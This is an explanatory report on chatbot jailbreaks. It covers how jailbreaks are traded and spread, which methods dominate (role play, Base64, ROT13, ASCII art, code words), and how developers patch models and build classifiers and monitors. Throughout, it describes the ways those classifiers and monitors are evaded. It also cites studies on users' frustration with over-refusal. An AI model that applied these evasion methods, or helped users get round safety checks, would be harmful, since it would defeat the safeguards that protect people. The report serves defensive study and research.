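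Some jailbreaks are now sold. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a report by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. According to the report, people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. They also advertise them on X, often with links to Discord, although the report's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, called this last point "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". Of these platforms, only Discord was among the 14 sources of 2023, so the older figures can't show whether this division of labour is new.

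### How much of this is formatting tricks?

Formatting tricks make up very little of what researchers have collected. Liu and colleagues sorted their 78 prompts from JailbreakChat into ten patterns and grouped those into three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation, for example through role play. "Attention shifting" gives the model another task, such as continuing a story. "Privilege escalation" claims some special authority to lift the rules. A prompt could belong to several types. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts (97%), privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%.

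None of the ten patterns is an encoding or ASCII art. Translation comes closest, but only one prompt used it. This count follows from the number of tests. Liu and colleagues tried every prompt five times on each of five questions per forbidden category, which makes 25 attempts per prompt in each category, and translation accounts for 25 attempts in each. The same calculation shows that two prompts presented the request as part of a computer program, which is at best a borderline formatting trick. These program prompts were the least successful pattern, because ChatGPT sometimes explained the program without answering the question inside it.

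The larger collection gives the same impression. Shen and colleagues named their 11 large clusters after what the prompts have in common, such as invented characters, fictional worlds, claims of an exception to the rules and pairs of speakers who contradict each other. None is built around an unusual form of writing. For 2025, the best clue is that Gasmi and colleagues classed 24 of their 36 GitHub prompts as technical. Those 24 make up 12% of their whole collection, but "technical" is probably a much wider category than formatting tricks. In their tests, Base64 succeeded 2.7% of the time and ROT13 1.2%, compared with 4.9% for emotional manipulation. These rates don't show how common the encodings are on forums, because the researchers applied the encodings themselves.

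These counts probably miss some formatting tricks. The collections contain only finished prompts that people posted for others to copy, so they leave out comments that merely recommend an encoding by name. Clustering by Levenshtein distance can also miss these tricks, because two different questions in Base64 may have hardly any text in common, whereas two role-play prompts that share a long introduction will end up in the same cluster. Even so, a method that thousands of people used would surely have left more traces than one translation prompt among 78. Role play was far more popular, at least in public and in English, the language of most of these forums.

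### From research paper to newspaper

Ordinary users created DAN, and researchers studied it later. Liu and colleagues had collected several versions by late April 2023. ArtPrompt, the ASCII-art attack, spread from researchers to the public. Jiang and colleagues posted their paper online on 19 February 2024. The technology site Tom's Hardware covered it in early March and Ars Technica followed by mid-March, about five months before the researchers presented the work at a conference in August.

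A university experiment therefore reached the general public about as quickly as a 2023 jailbreak moved from a forum to a website. But a news story mostly tells readers that a method exists and outlines how it works, while a forum post usually supplies a finished text to paste into a chat window. Publicity also doesn't prove that many people used the method. Shen and colleagues stopped collecting two months before the ArtPrompt paper came out, and Gasmi and colleagues name Base64, ROT13 and Unicode substitution among their alterations but not ASCII art, so we can't tell from either collection how many people tried it.

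## Why do text workarounds pass so easily from person to person?

A jailbreak is a piece of text, so anyone can copy and paste one that somebody else spent hours finding. One that works for one user often works for others on the same chatbot, and for many kinds of request. The evidence for these properties is fairly good, at least for 2023, but the evidence that they cause jailbreaks to spread is weaker, because nobody seems to have compared jailbreaks that are easy to copy with ones that are hard to copy.

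### Copying takes little skill

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of whom they found through online discussions. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The group included professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Several had doctorates, and one had dropped out of community college. One interviewee made a game of challenging friends and family to get a model to misbehave.

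Inie and colleagues argue that chatbots are the first computer systems that people can hack in ordinary language, without knowing anything about computing. They cite a 92-person experiment in which people with no special training jailbroke models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge higher did better. This is good evidence that people need little skill to find a jailbreak, and they need even less to copy one that someone else has found.

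Formatting tricks are harder to reuse than role-play prompts. A role-play prompt often works for a new question unchanged, but with an encoding the user has to convert each new question. ASCII art is even harder to reuse, because a copied drawing hides only the word it spells. This may help explain why role play dominates the public collections. Encodings are still easy to recommend, because one user only has to tell another the name. One interviewee mentioned using Base64 and ROT13 about half a year before Wei and colleagues published their tests.

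Users can also see whether a chatbot has refused, so they can revise a prompt and retry it within a minute. Inie and colleagues note that almost anyone who can read the output can judge it. This is true of a rude poem but much less true of technical instructions, which may be wrong even when they read fluently.

### One weakness, many users

Millions of people use the same few models, so everyone else can usually exploit a weakness that one person finds. In 2023, jailbreak writers mostly targeted one model. The website FlowGPT required users to name the model each prompt was for, and Shen and colleagues found that about 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4.

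Two people who send the same text may get different replies, because a chatbot's wording is partly random. A shared weakness therefore gives each user a similar chance of success, which may be small.

One prompt can also work for many requests. Shen and colleagues tested 55 popular jailbreaks on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. On GPT-3.5, 37 of the prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time, and 15 succeeded more than 95% of the time. The model answered 41% of such questions without a jailbreak, so the prompts account for only part of these success rates, but the increase is still large. The evidence is strong for that model and those prompts, nearly all of which relied on role play or false claims about the rules.

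Whether a jailbreak carries over to other models is less certain. Shen and colleagues also tried the prompts, most of which people had written for ChatGPT, on models from four other developers:

| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Success with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 53% | 91% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 60% | 97% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 48% | 95% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 86% | 94% |

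Dolly's result means little, because that model hardly refused anything in the first place. The table also gives the result for the best of 55 prompts on each model, and the best prompt may differ between models. Still, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

By 2025, workarounds appeared to transfer much less well between models. Gasmi and colleagues report that only 12 of their 71 ways of altering a prompt (16.9%) succeeded more than 2% of the time across several model families. Their success rates are in some doubt, as the previous section explained, but companies' safety training could plausibly have diverged since 2023.

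### How software exploits differ

A software exploit uses a programming error to make a computer do something its owner doesn't allow. It often depends on the program's exact version and setup. The Morris worm of 1988, which Inie and colleagues mention as an early example, used a loophole in the Unix mail program sendmail that worked only where a debugging option was on. The worm could run on only two families of computer.

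The worm nevertheless disabled much of the early internet, because it copied itself from machine to machine. Software exploits can therefore spread faster than any jailbreak that people pass on by hand. Skilled programmers can also package an exploit as a tool for people who don't understand it. But exploits usually take more work to adapt to a new target than jailbreaks, which often need no adapting.

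A closer parallel to the formatting trick is the old practice of disguising forbidden words to get past e-mail spam filters. Inie and colleagues point out that this took little knowledge but also did little damage.

Chatbots have versions and settings too. A company may add instructions or a safety classifier, so a prompt that works in one app can fail in another that uses the same model. The company can also change a chatbot for all its users at once, whereas a software error remains on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the update.

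According to the Greek news outlet LiFO's summary of the Guardian's 2026 interviews with jailbreakers, a conventional security researcher typically finds a specific technical flaw, but a chatbot's weakness may lie in a phrase or a role, and the same words often have innocent uses. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, told the Guardian that getting truly dangerous material out of the most advanced models can take days of specialised work. Less serious examples take a few minutes. Even after days of searching, the finder can post the result in seconds.

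### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone spends four hours finding a jailbreak and posts it on a forum. Each day 2,000 new people see the post and 5% of them try the prompt, which works for 30% of those who try it. The developer patches it after 20 days. The number of people who succeed is:

viewers per day × share who try × success rate × days until the patch

= 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 20 = 600

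The finder's four hours amount to 24 seconds for each person who succeeds, and a 40-hour search would amount to only four minutes. The formula doesn't include the finder's effort, so once a jailbreak is public, it makes no difference how hard it was to find.

The number of people who succeed with a workaround depends heavily on how much effort it takes. Suppose each user had to spend an hour adapting the method, as with some software exploits, and only one in 50 of those who would otherwise have tried it did so. Then 12 people would succeed instead of 600.

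Halving any of the four quantities halves the total, but some vary much more than others. Raising the success rate from 30% to 100% would increase the total from 600 to 2,000, while a post's audience can range from a few dozen people to hundreds of thousands. Audience size will therefore usually have the largest effect on how many people use a jailbreak. Developers have little control over the audience, but they can lower the success rate or patch sooner. At the 2% overall success rate that Gasmi and colleagues reported for 2025, the same post would lead to 40 successes.

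Patching after 10 days instead of 20 halves the total only if the daily audience stays the same. The audience might instead double every five days as people repost the prompt, or halve every five days as they lose interest:

| Daily audience | Successes, patch after 20 days | Successes, patch after 10 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Doubles every five days | 2,250 | 450 | 80% |
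| Halves every five days | 281 | 225 | 20% |

A quick patch is most valuable while a jailbreak is still spreading. In 2023, prompts took an average of 23 days to get from a forum to a prompt-sharing website, so a developer who patched a jailbreak within three weeks would often have done so before it reached the website's users.

The example assumes that the patch works completely, and it counts people rather than harm. One of the 600 might ask a single silly question and another a hundred dangerous ones.

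### Why people search and why they share

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another often got caught up in trial and error for an hour or two without planning to. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Some did it for a living, and one hoped it would lead to a job.

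Curiosity explains why people look for jailbreaks better than it explains why they publish them. Several interviewees mentioned the credit they got for adding to the discussion. An amusing reply can reach a large audience even when it isn't a jailbreak. About 100,000 people saw a rap song that one interviewee had asked ChatGPT to rewrite in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Other interviewees published to warn people. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's safeguards would fail against a clever opponent.

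Sharing also helped people improve their prompts. One interviewee described a core of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who built on one another's ideas like improv actors. Only one person recalled any criticism for making jailbreaks public.

These interviews provide little evidence about criminals, because the researchers looked for people who shared their methods openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. These enthusiasts also differ from ordinary users, and a survey is better evidence about that group. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week.

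About a quarter of them, 231 people, had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, roughly two-thirds of the 351 who had ever met a refusal. Some did it for entertainment, some to test the chatbot's limits and some to get particular information. Between 120 and 129 people gave each reason, and some gave more than one. The question was broad enough to include someone who only reworded a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether the attempts succeeded or whether anyone shared them, and their list of reasons did not include status or a wish to do harm.

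Two people added their own reasons, and both suggest annoyance at over-refusal. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, found that participants rated a flat refusal far below a full answer and found it more frustrating. A refusal with an explanation did somewhat better. The study did not test whether frustrated people go on to try jailbreaks.

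The Guardian's interviews, as LiFO reports them, show a similar mixture of motives in 2026. Valen Tagliabue, who studied psychology and cognitive science, manipulates chatbots emotionally and reports what he finds to their developers. He has done well in jailbreaking competitions but says money is not his main reason. The work can be distressing, and he described crying the day after one success. David McCarthy, who runs a Discord server with almost 9,000 members, says he likes to learn rules in order to bend them, and accepts that some people might use the techniques for something dangerous. According to LiFO, other members of such communities resent the companies' filters or have darker aims.

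*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes users who try to jailbreak suspicious social media accounts, hoping to expose chatbots posing as people. These users want nothing harmful from the model, and the trick is only useful if other people see the result.

There is good evidence that curiosity and play are common motives. The evidence for status and over-refusal is weaker, and it can't show how many people mean harm. Even a small number could matter, because a prompt posted as a joke works equally well for a criminal.

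### New models and news stories

A new model gives many people the same target on the same day. Inie and colleagues write that each time a big company released a new model, users publicly exposed flaws within hours. The first person to find a flaw may get the credit, and others can retry their old prompts. Many people are reading about the model that day, so a screenshot reaches a larger audience than it would a month later.

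Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI introduced more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. Users may have responded by writing more elaborate prompts. But prompt length doesn't measure popularity, and three months are too few to rule out coincidence.

News stories reach people who never visit a jailbreak forum, but most of them will never try the method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200,000 people read an article, one in a thousand tries the method, and it works for 30% of those who do. That makes 60 successes, a tenth of the forum post's total. The article could have a greater indirect effect if it led a few skilled readers to write and post new versions. None of the studies described here measured either effect, so the claim that press coverage spreads jailbreaks is plausible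 but untested.

Press coverage may also favour less harmful examples. Several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed doubted that the offensive replies that attracted the most coverage were the most harmful. They worried more about misinformation and automated hacking.

### Failed prompts and unchecked claims

A jailbreak can spread widely even if it rarely works. If 1,000 people try a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time, about ten will get an answer. If those ten post screenshots and the other 990 post nothing, the prompt will look reliable even though the screenshots are real.

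Comments on a post sometimes correct such impressions, but many of the prompts people share fail. Some even make a chatbot less willing to help. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote political campaign e-mails when they asked directly but declined when they added a jailbreak that gave it a character interested only in pleasing men.

Screenshots are easy to fake and hard to check. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* reproduces one that circulated widely on Reddit in 2023. In it, an account with a Russian flag as its picture posts misinformation about the war in Ukraine and then appears to reveal itself as a chatbot. The paper labels the image unverified.

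Researchers can also exaggerate how well jailbreaks work. Souly and colleagues write that most papers presenting a new jailbreak call it highly effective, often with a success rate near 100%, and that most of these claims are probably substantially exaggerated. They blame the lack of a standard test, which leaves each team to choose its own questions and scoring method.

Even careful scoring is difficult. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated methods for judging whether a jailbreak had succeeded and found that their agreement with people varied substantially, even when the same model did the judging. The methods were also less accurate on a set of ambiguous replies that contained no outright refusals. Forum users are most likely to mistake replies like these for successes, since the chatbot hasn't refused.

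## What happens to a workaround after the developer patches it?

The reported prompt usually stops working, but altered versions often last longer. How much longer depends on what the developer changed. A patch can be new training examples for the chatbot, a retrained safety classifier, a filter rule, or a new system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before each conversation).

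### Four kinds of patch

A developer can patch the chatbot itself by adding disguised requests, paired with refusals, to its refusal training. The model may or may not then refuse similar requests. GPT-4's refusal training, for example, carried over only partly to requests written in Base64. This is also the slowest kind of patch, because retraining a leading model takes so long.

A classifier is smaller than the chatbot, and a developer can retrain it without changing the chatbot. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the classifier it sells. Sangfor's automated system takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the whole job by hand.

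A filter rule blocks every message that contains a certain pattern of text. It is only a line or two long, so a developer could presumably deploy it within hours, but it covers very little. A rule that matches "hello" in Base64, `aGVsbG8=`, doesn't match "goodbye", which is `Z29vZGJ5ZQ==`. A rule against all Base64 would catch both but would also block programmers who use the encoding at work.

A new system prompt should be about as quick to deploy as a filter rule. It can address a whole jailbreak method, for example by telling the model to judge encoded text by its meaning, but it helps only if the model follows it. None of the studies described here measured how long either change takes to deploy.

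### ChatGPT's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues provide the best early evidence on patches. They tested 55 prompts from the 11 large clusters and 129 from the rest of their collection on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success without a jailbreak | Average of the 55 | Best of the 55 | Average of the 129 | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
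| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

After the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. The June update had made almost no difference, although DAN had been public since January. One prompt that worked more than 95% of the time on the earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for over 240 days.

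When users asked prohibited questions directly, the model answered about as many as before, so OpenAI seems to have targeted the jailbreaks rather than the questions. The new version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request came with a blocked prompt, so it apparently recognised the prompts, whatever the question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added an undisclosed safeguard, but outside tests can't show whether it was new training or a separate filter.

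Reworded versions of the prompts recovered much of the lost success, averaging 27% to 39%. Three of the 129 less common prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

### A detector that retrains every week

A developer who patches a classifier will have to patch it again as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date and whether regular retraining helps. It covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages.

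About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are the simulated picks from JailbreakChat described earlier, and some 900 come from Shen and colleagues' collection, relabelled by hand. Most were templates with no question in them, so the researchers added a different harmful question to each to keep the detector from memorising the questions. The harmless messages come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. To check these for jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues had a model answer every message, then read the roughly 1,200 that drew toxic replies and found 54 jailbreaks.

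The detector is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from harmless messages. Without retraining, its miss rate rose over nine months to the 5.5% mentioned earlier. Any detector can catch more jailbreaks if it is allowed more false alarms, so the researchers compared training methods at fixed false-alarm rates:

| Training | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false alarms | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false alarms |
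|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the last row, the current detector labels each week's new messages, and the researchers train the next detector on these and all the earlier data. Nobody labels messages by hand after the first month. At the stricter false-alarm rate, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as much as weekly human labelling did.

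The method needs an accurate first detector. When Piet and colleagues labelled only the first week by hand, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, no better than one they never retrained. With human labels every week, the detector still caught 99.8%. If the first detector makes too many mistakes, later versions trained on its labels probably repeat them.

The 99.7% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the simulated samples repeat the same 76 jailbreaks with different questions attached. The researchers assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. The result is good evidence that weekly retraining can keep up with people who copy prompts, but weaker evidence that it can keep up with people who rewrite them.

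Self-training failed on attack methods that weren't in the dataset. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two such methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which use algorithms to generate their text. The detector caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

They therefore built a second system, "active monitoring", which looks at what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a 1% false alarm rate.

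Active monitoring might not work as well on formatting tricks. Most of its failures on the computed attacks happened because it couldn't separate the jailbreak from the question when part of the message was nonsense. In a Base64 request, the disguise and the question are the same string, so monitoring can't separate them until something decodes the string.

### Learning from one example

Weekly retraining depends on a steady supply of new jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) examined how much a developer can learn from a single successful example of each jailbreak method. It tested six methods on GPT-4o and two small open models, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier screening the messages.

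A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these to build five patches. The first retrained the classifier, and the second showed the classifier the most similar known attacks each time it judged a message. The third trained a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the text. The fourth was a set of filter rules, and the fifth added a warning to the user's message, much like changing the system prompt.

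Peng and colleagues then tested each patch on new requests that used the same methods and on variants that were not among the examples used to develop it. For the cipher method, those examples used the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the new variant used Morse code.

Retraining the classifier worked best. It cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the known methods and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Filter rules cut the rate more than 15-fold on known methods, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did. The added text sometimes worked better on variants than on the originals. All five patches made the system refuse more harmless messages, but retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase.

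Without the imitations, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks, averaged over known methods and variants, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Imitations may be less useful for attacks that use encodings, because a language model can make mistakes when it writes encoded text. Peng and colleagues show one failed imitation, written in ASCII codes, that strays from the intended request. An ordinary program could encode such examples without errors.

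The 93.6% is an average over six methods, so it doesn't show how well a patch trained on the Caesar cipher works against Morse code. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can find successful jailbreaks by reviewing conversations afterwards, and they acknowledge that catching them then may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

Later systems try to find new attacks automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, began by testing a Llama Guard classifier, which blocked 72% of unsafe requests in plain English but only 12% of the same requests in Base64. Their own detector flags any message that differs too much from its training data, and then learns from it. It measures the difference as a distance:

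*d*(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers the detector uses to represent the message, *μ* is the average for safe or unsafe training messages, whichever is nearer, and Σ accounts for how much the numbers normally vary. The detector typically needed two rounds of adjustment to perform best on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the slowest case took 38. These rounds are steps of computation, so they don't show how many hours or days a patch would take.

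This approach should work better on encodings, which look unlike ordinary text, than on dangerous requests in plain language. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, it never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the wording was ordinary.

Ming and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence of how broadly a patch protects. Between April and June 2026, they patched Sangfor's classifier against three disguises (classical Chinese, role play and mathematical symbols) and three new harmful topics, one at a time. For each patch, language models wrote about 4,000 examples. Half were harmless, so that the classifier would not treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

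They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked messages that were harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that it blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a scale where 100 is perfect, the scores for the three disguises were:

| Latest patch | Classical Chinese | Role play | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 84 | 58 |
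| Classical Chinese | 97 | 87 | 57 |
| Last of the three harmful topics | 95 | 87 | 67 |
| Role play | 96 | 98 | 69 |
| Mathematical symbols | 96 | 98 | 97 |

Patching one disguise could also protect against other versions of it, but did little against different disguises. The classifier's score on mathematical symbols rose only from 58 to 69 over five patches for other disguises, then jumped to 97 after it trained on mathematical symbols. That last patch also raised the score from 77 to 92 on a published attack of the same type that was not in the training data.

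A classifier's F1 score can rise without the classifier catching more attacks. Before any patches, one classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play messages but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Patching it by training on role play cut those false alarms to 2% and left the share of attacks caught almost unchanged.

Ming and colleagues report that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. They counted a threat as handled once the classifier scored at least 95 on it without its scores on earlier threats dropping much. The system failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. These figures come from the company that makes the system.

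Two other systems look for attacks before customers report them. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier on attacks that a second program keeps inventing, and reports that the classifier catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe messages across nine tests. That average doesn't measure false alarms. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches for new jailbreak papers and datasets, so it can find a method only after someone has published it.

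### Three possible outcomes

Consider again the chatbot that must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel. Suppose it has answered "Who did it?" in Morse code, and the developer has patched it. Three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | "Who did it?" in Morse code | "Name the killer" in Morse code | The same questions in other encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method survives in variants | Refused | Answered | Answered |
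| The prompt dies, and its variants with it | Refused | Refused | Answered |
| The whole class closes | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Retesting the reported prompt can't distinguish these three cases, because the chatbot refuses it in all of them. The developer also has to test variants and encodings that it didn't use to make the patch. Harmless questions are a useful control. If the chatbot refuses "What is the capital of France?" in Morse code, the developer may have blocked Morse code altogether. If the chatbot can't read the question, the weakness may return with a more capable model.

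Even if 100 new variants all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In November 2023, most of the popular jailbreak prompts stopped working on GPT-3.5, but reworded versions using the same methods still worked. Sangfor's patches did better because they also covered a published attack of the same type, but other disguises still needed separate patches.

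Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) comes closest to claiming that a whole class of workarounds no longer works. Testers from the two government institutes found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations in an encoding. Anthropic says it redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of patching only that jailbreak. The testers also used ciphers and swapped characters, and the company says its improved classifiers block disguised content "regardless of encoding method".

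Anthropic published no success rates to support this claim. The testers had also recently found another effective universal jailbreak by automated search, so the safeguards still had weaknesses. Quartz (2026) reports that, after an incident involving Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the industry has no consistent way of evaluating and responding to jailbreaks.

### Why old prompts keep circulating

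Forum posts that share a workaround stay online after the developer patches it. On sites that rank prompts by total votes, a popular prompt can stay near the top long after it stops working.

Many old prompts also still work on some models. A patch to one company's chatbot doesn't protect its competitors' models, and developers can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A company may keep offering an older version to programmers after it releases a new one. If a prompt works for the user who reported it but fails for a reader, the two may be using different models.

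Few patches are complete. The best of the 55 popular prompts still succeeded 48% of the time on the November version of GPT-3.5. After one refusal, a user can't tell whether the prompt has stopped working or the attempt was unlucky, and trying again takes almost no effort. People also have reason to keep old prompts because a model update can accidentally reopen a weakness. To guard against this, Ming and colleagues include earlier threats every time they retrain their classifier, and check that its scores on them haven't dropped. These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies asked people why they keep sharing prompts that no longer work.

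## Which defences cover unusual text forms, and what do they cost?

The strongest published results come from a pair of safety classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the chatbot's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a pair cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude from 86% to under 5%. Developers can also convert messages to plain text, train the chatbot on disguised requests, train it to reason before it answers, or watch for accounts that keep triggering the classifiers. These defences address different reasons disguised requests succeed, and most require more computation or block some harmless requests.

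### Converting the message to plain text

Input normalisation lets a safety classifier check Base64 messages even if it can't read Base64. A program searches each message for text that might be encoded, decodes it, and passes the result to the classifier. The developer can also give the decoded text to the chatbot, whose ordinary refusal training then applies. In 2023, GPT-4 refused harmful requests far more reliably in plain English than in Base64, so decoding alone could have closed much of that gap.

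Normalisation takes little work for any disguise with a fixed rule. A short program can decode Morse code, delete invisible characters, or replace a Cyrillic *о* in the middle of an English word with a Latin *o*, but it must leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged in a Russian word.

The hard part is recognising which text is encoded. The word "open", for example, is also valid Base64 for three meaningless bytes, so the program has to check whether a decoded string makes sense before using it. It should also keep the original message, because a chatbot needs the original Base64 string to answer a programmer who asks why it is broken.

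No simple rule turns a poem or an ASCII-art drawing back into a plain request. A developer can have a language model paraphrase such messages, as Jiang and colleagues did with ASCII art, but the model may drop the hidden word or guess it wrongly. Sharma and colleagues used a similar step to grade their tests. One language model converted disguised replies into plain English, and another judged whether they were harmful. They did not test the conversion as a defence.

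### Adding disguised requests to refusal training

If refusal training fails on Base64 because the training data never included it, the obvious remedy is to add it. A developer can use a program to rewrite the existing harmful requests in many notations and languages, pair each version with a refusal, and fine-tune the chatbot on these examples. The training set also needs harmless requests in the same forms, paired with normal answers, so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse those too.

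Training a model to refuse requests in unusual text forms addresses mismatched generalisation directly, but only for the forms the developer thought to include. Sharma and colleagues tried training a model on attacks that had succeeded against it, and found that what it learned did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from text to code. They give no figures for these preliminary experiments, but say the results led them to try separate classifiers. A developer who relies on refusal training alone may have to retrain the model for each new disguise.

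### Training the model to reason about the request

Many recent chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply. A developer can train a chatbot to use this reasoning to decode the message, restate it in ordinary words, compare it with the policy, and then decide whether to answer. If someone asked "Who did it?" in Morse code, the chatbot from the earlier example would first write the question in English, then note that it must not reveal the murderer.

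Having a model write out the request in plain words before answering should help if it detects harm more clearly once it has written those words, because they would otherwise appear only partway through the answer.

The ability to reason is not enough to protect a chatbot. The small Qwen3 models described earlier gave more unsafe answers with their "thinking" switched on, and attacks that combined techniques got past gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety. A chatbot has to be trained to use its reasoning to check the request, and that training may have the same gaps in coverage as ordinary refusal training.

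Reasoning also takes time and computing power. A 2024 study gave reasoning models more computing time to resist attacks. Sharma and colleagues consider this approach promising but warn of delays and potentially large costs. When they had a model reason in words about whether a user's message was harmful, it wrote 233 tokens on average, while the average Claude reply in their sample was 607 tokens long. A chatbot that reasoned at that length before every reply would therefore write roughly 38% more text.

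### Checking the request

An input classifier scores each message for harmfulness and blocks any that score above a threshold, even if the chatbot itself would not have refused them.

But the classifier has to understand the request, and developers usually make it smaller than the chatbot to save money. If it can't decode text that the chatbot reads easily, it finds nothing harmful and lets the message through, as Llama Guard did with most of the Base64 requests described earlier. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reports that the security company Adversa AI claimed in August 2026 that encrypted instructions had passed the safety filters of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, which could decrypt them. Adversa AI's success rate against Gemini had fallen by then.

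Such cases are the reason for the principle of safety-capability parity, and Sharma and colleagues provide some direct evidence for it. They trained classifiers of five sizes from the same model series on the same data. Larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at a fixed false-alarm rate, and larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on disguises not in their training data.

A classifier can also block messages without decoding them. Sharma and colleagues instructed their input classifier to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the chatbot a cipher or a new language, whatever the messages mean, and any conversation that is completely unintelligible. These rules also block a novelist who wants to practise an invented language with the chatbot.

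### Checking the reply

An output classifier reads the chatbot's reply, so it could catch a harmful answer to a request in ASCII art or Morse code even if it couldn't decode the request. The classifier can therefore be less capable than the chatbot, as long as the reply is in plain language.

Chatbots usually display a reply as they write it, so a check on the output has to run at the same time. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

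The system can't take back text the user has already seen. To measure how much harmful text users would see before a block, the researchers examined 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which their classifiers blocked 96.7%. They cut each reply blocked by the output classifier at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model graded the text before the cut as harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

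A good classifier also needs reliable software around it. In an early test of the system, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. One tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

Output checking is less reliable when the reply is also disguised. A reply in Base64 still contains its full meaning, so a classifier that has learned to decode Base64 can catch it. Code words are harder to catch because their meaning may depend on earlier messages. If the user and the chatbot have agreed to call the butler "the turnip", the reply "The turnip did it" tells the user the ending, but a classifier that reads only the reply can't detect that.

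*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers used code words, metaphors and riddles to get past Anthropic's output classifier. Testers also got requests past the input classifier by scattering the parts of a question through a longer text, where each part looked harmless, and having the chatbot put them together.

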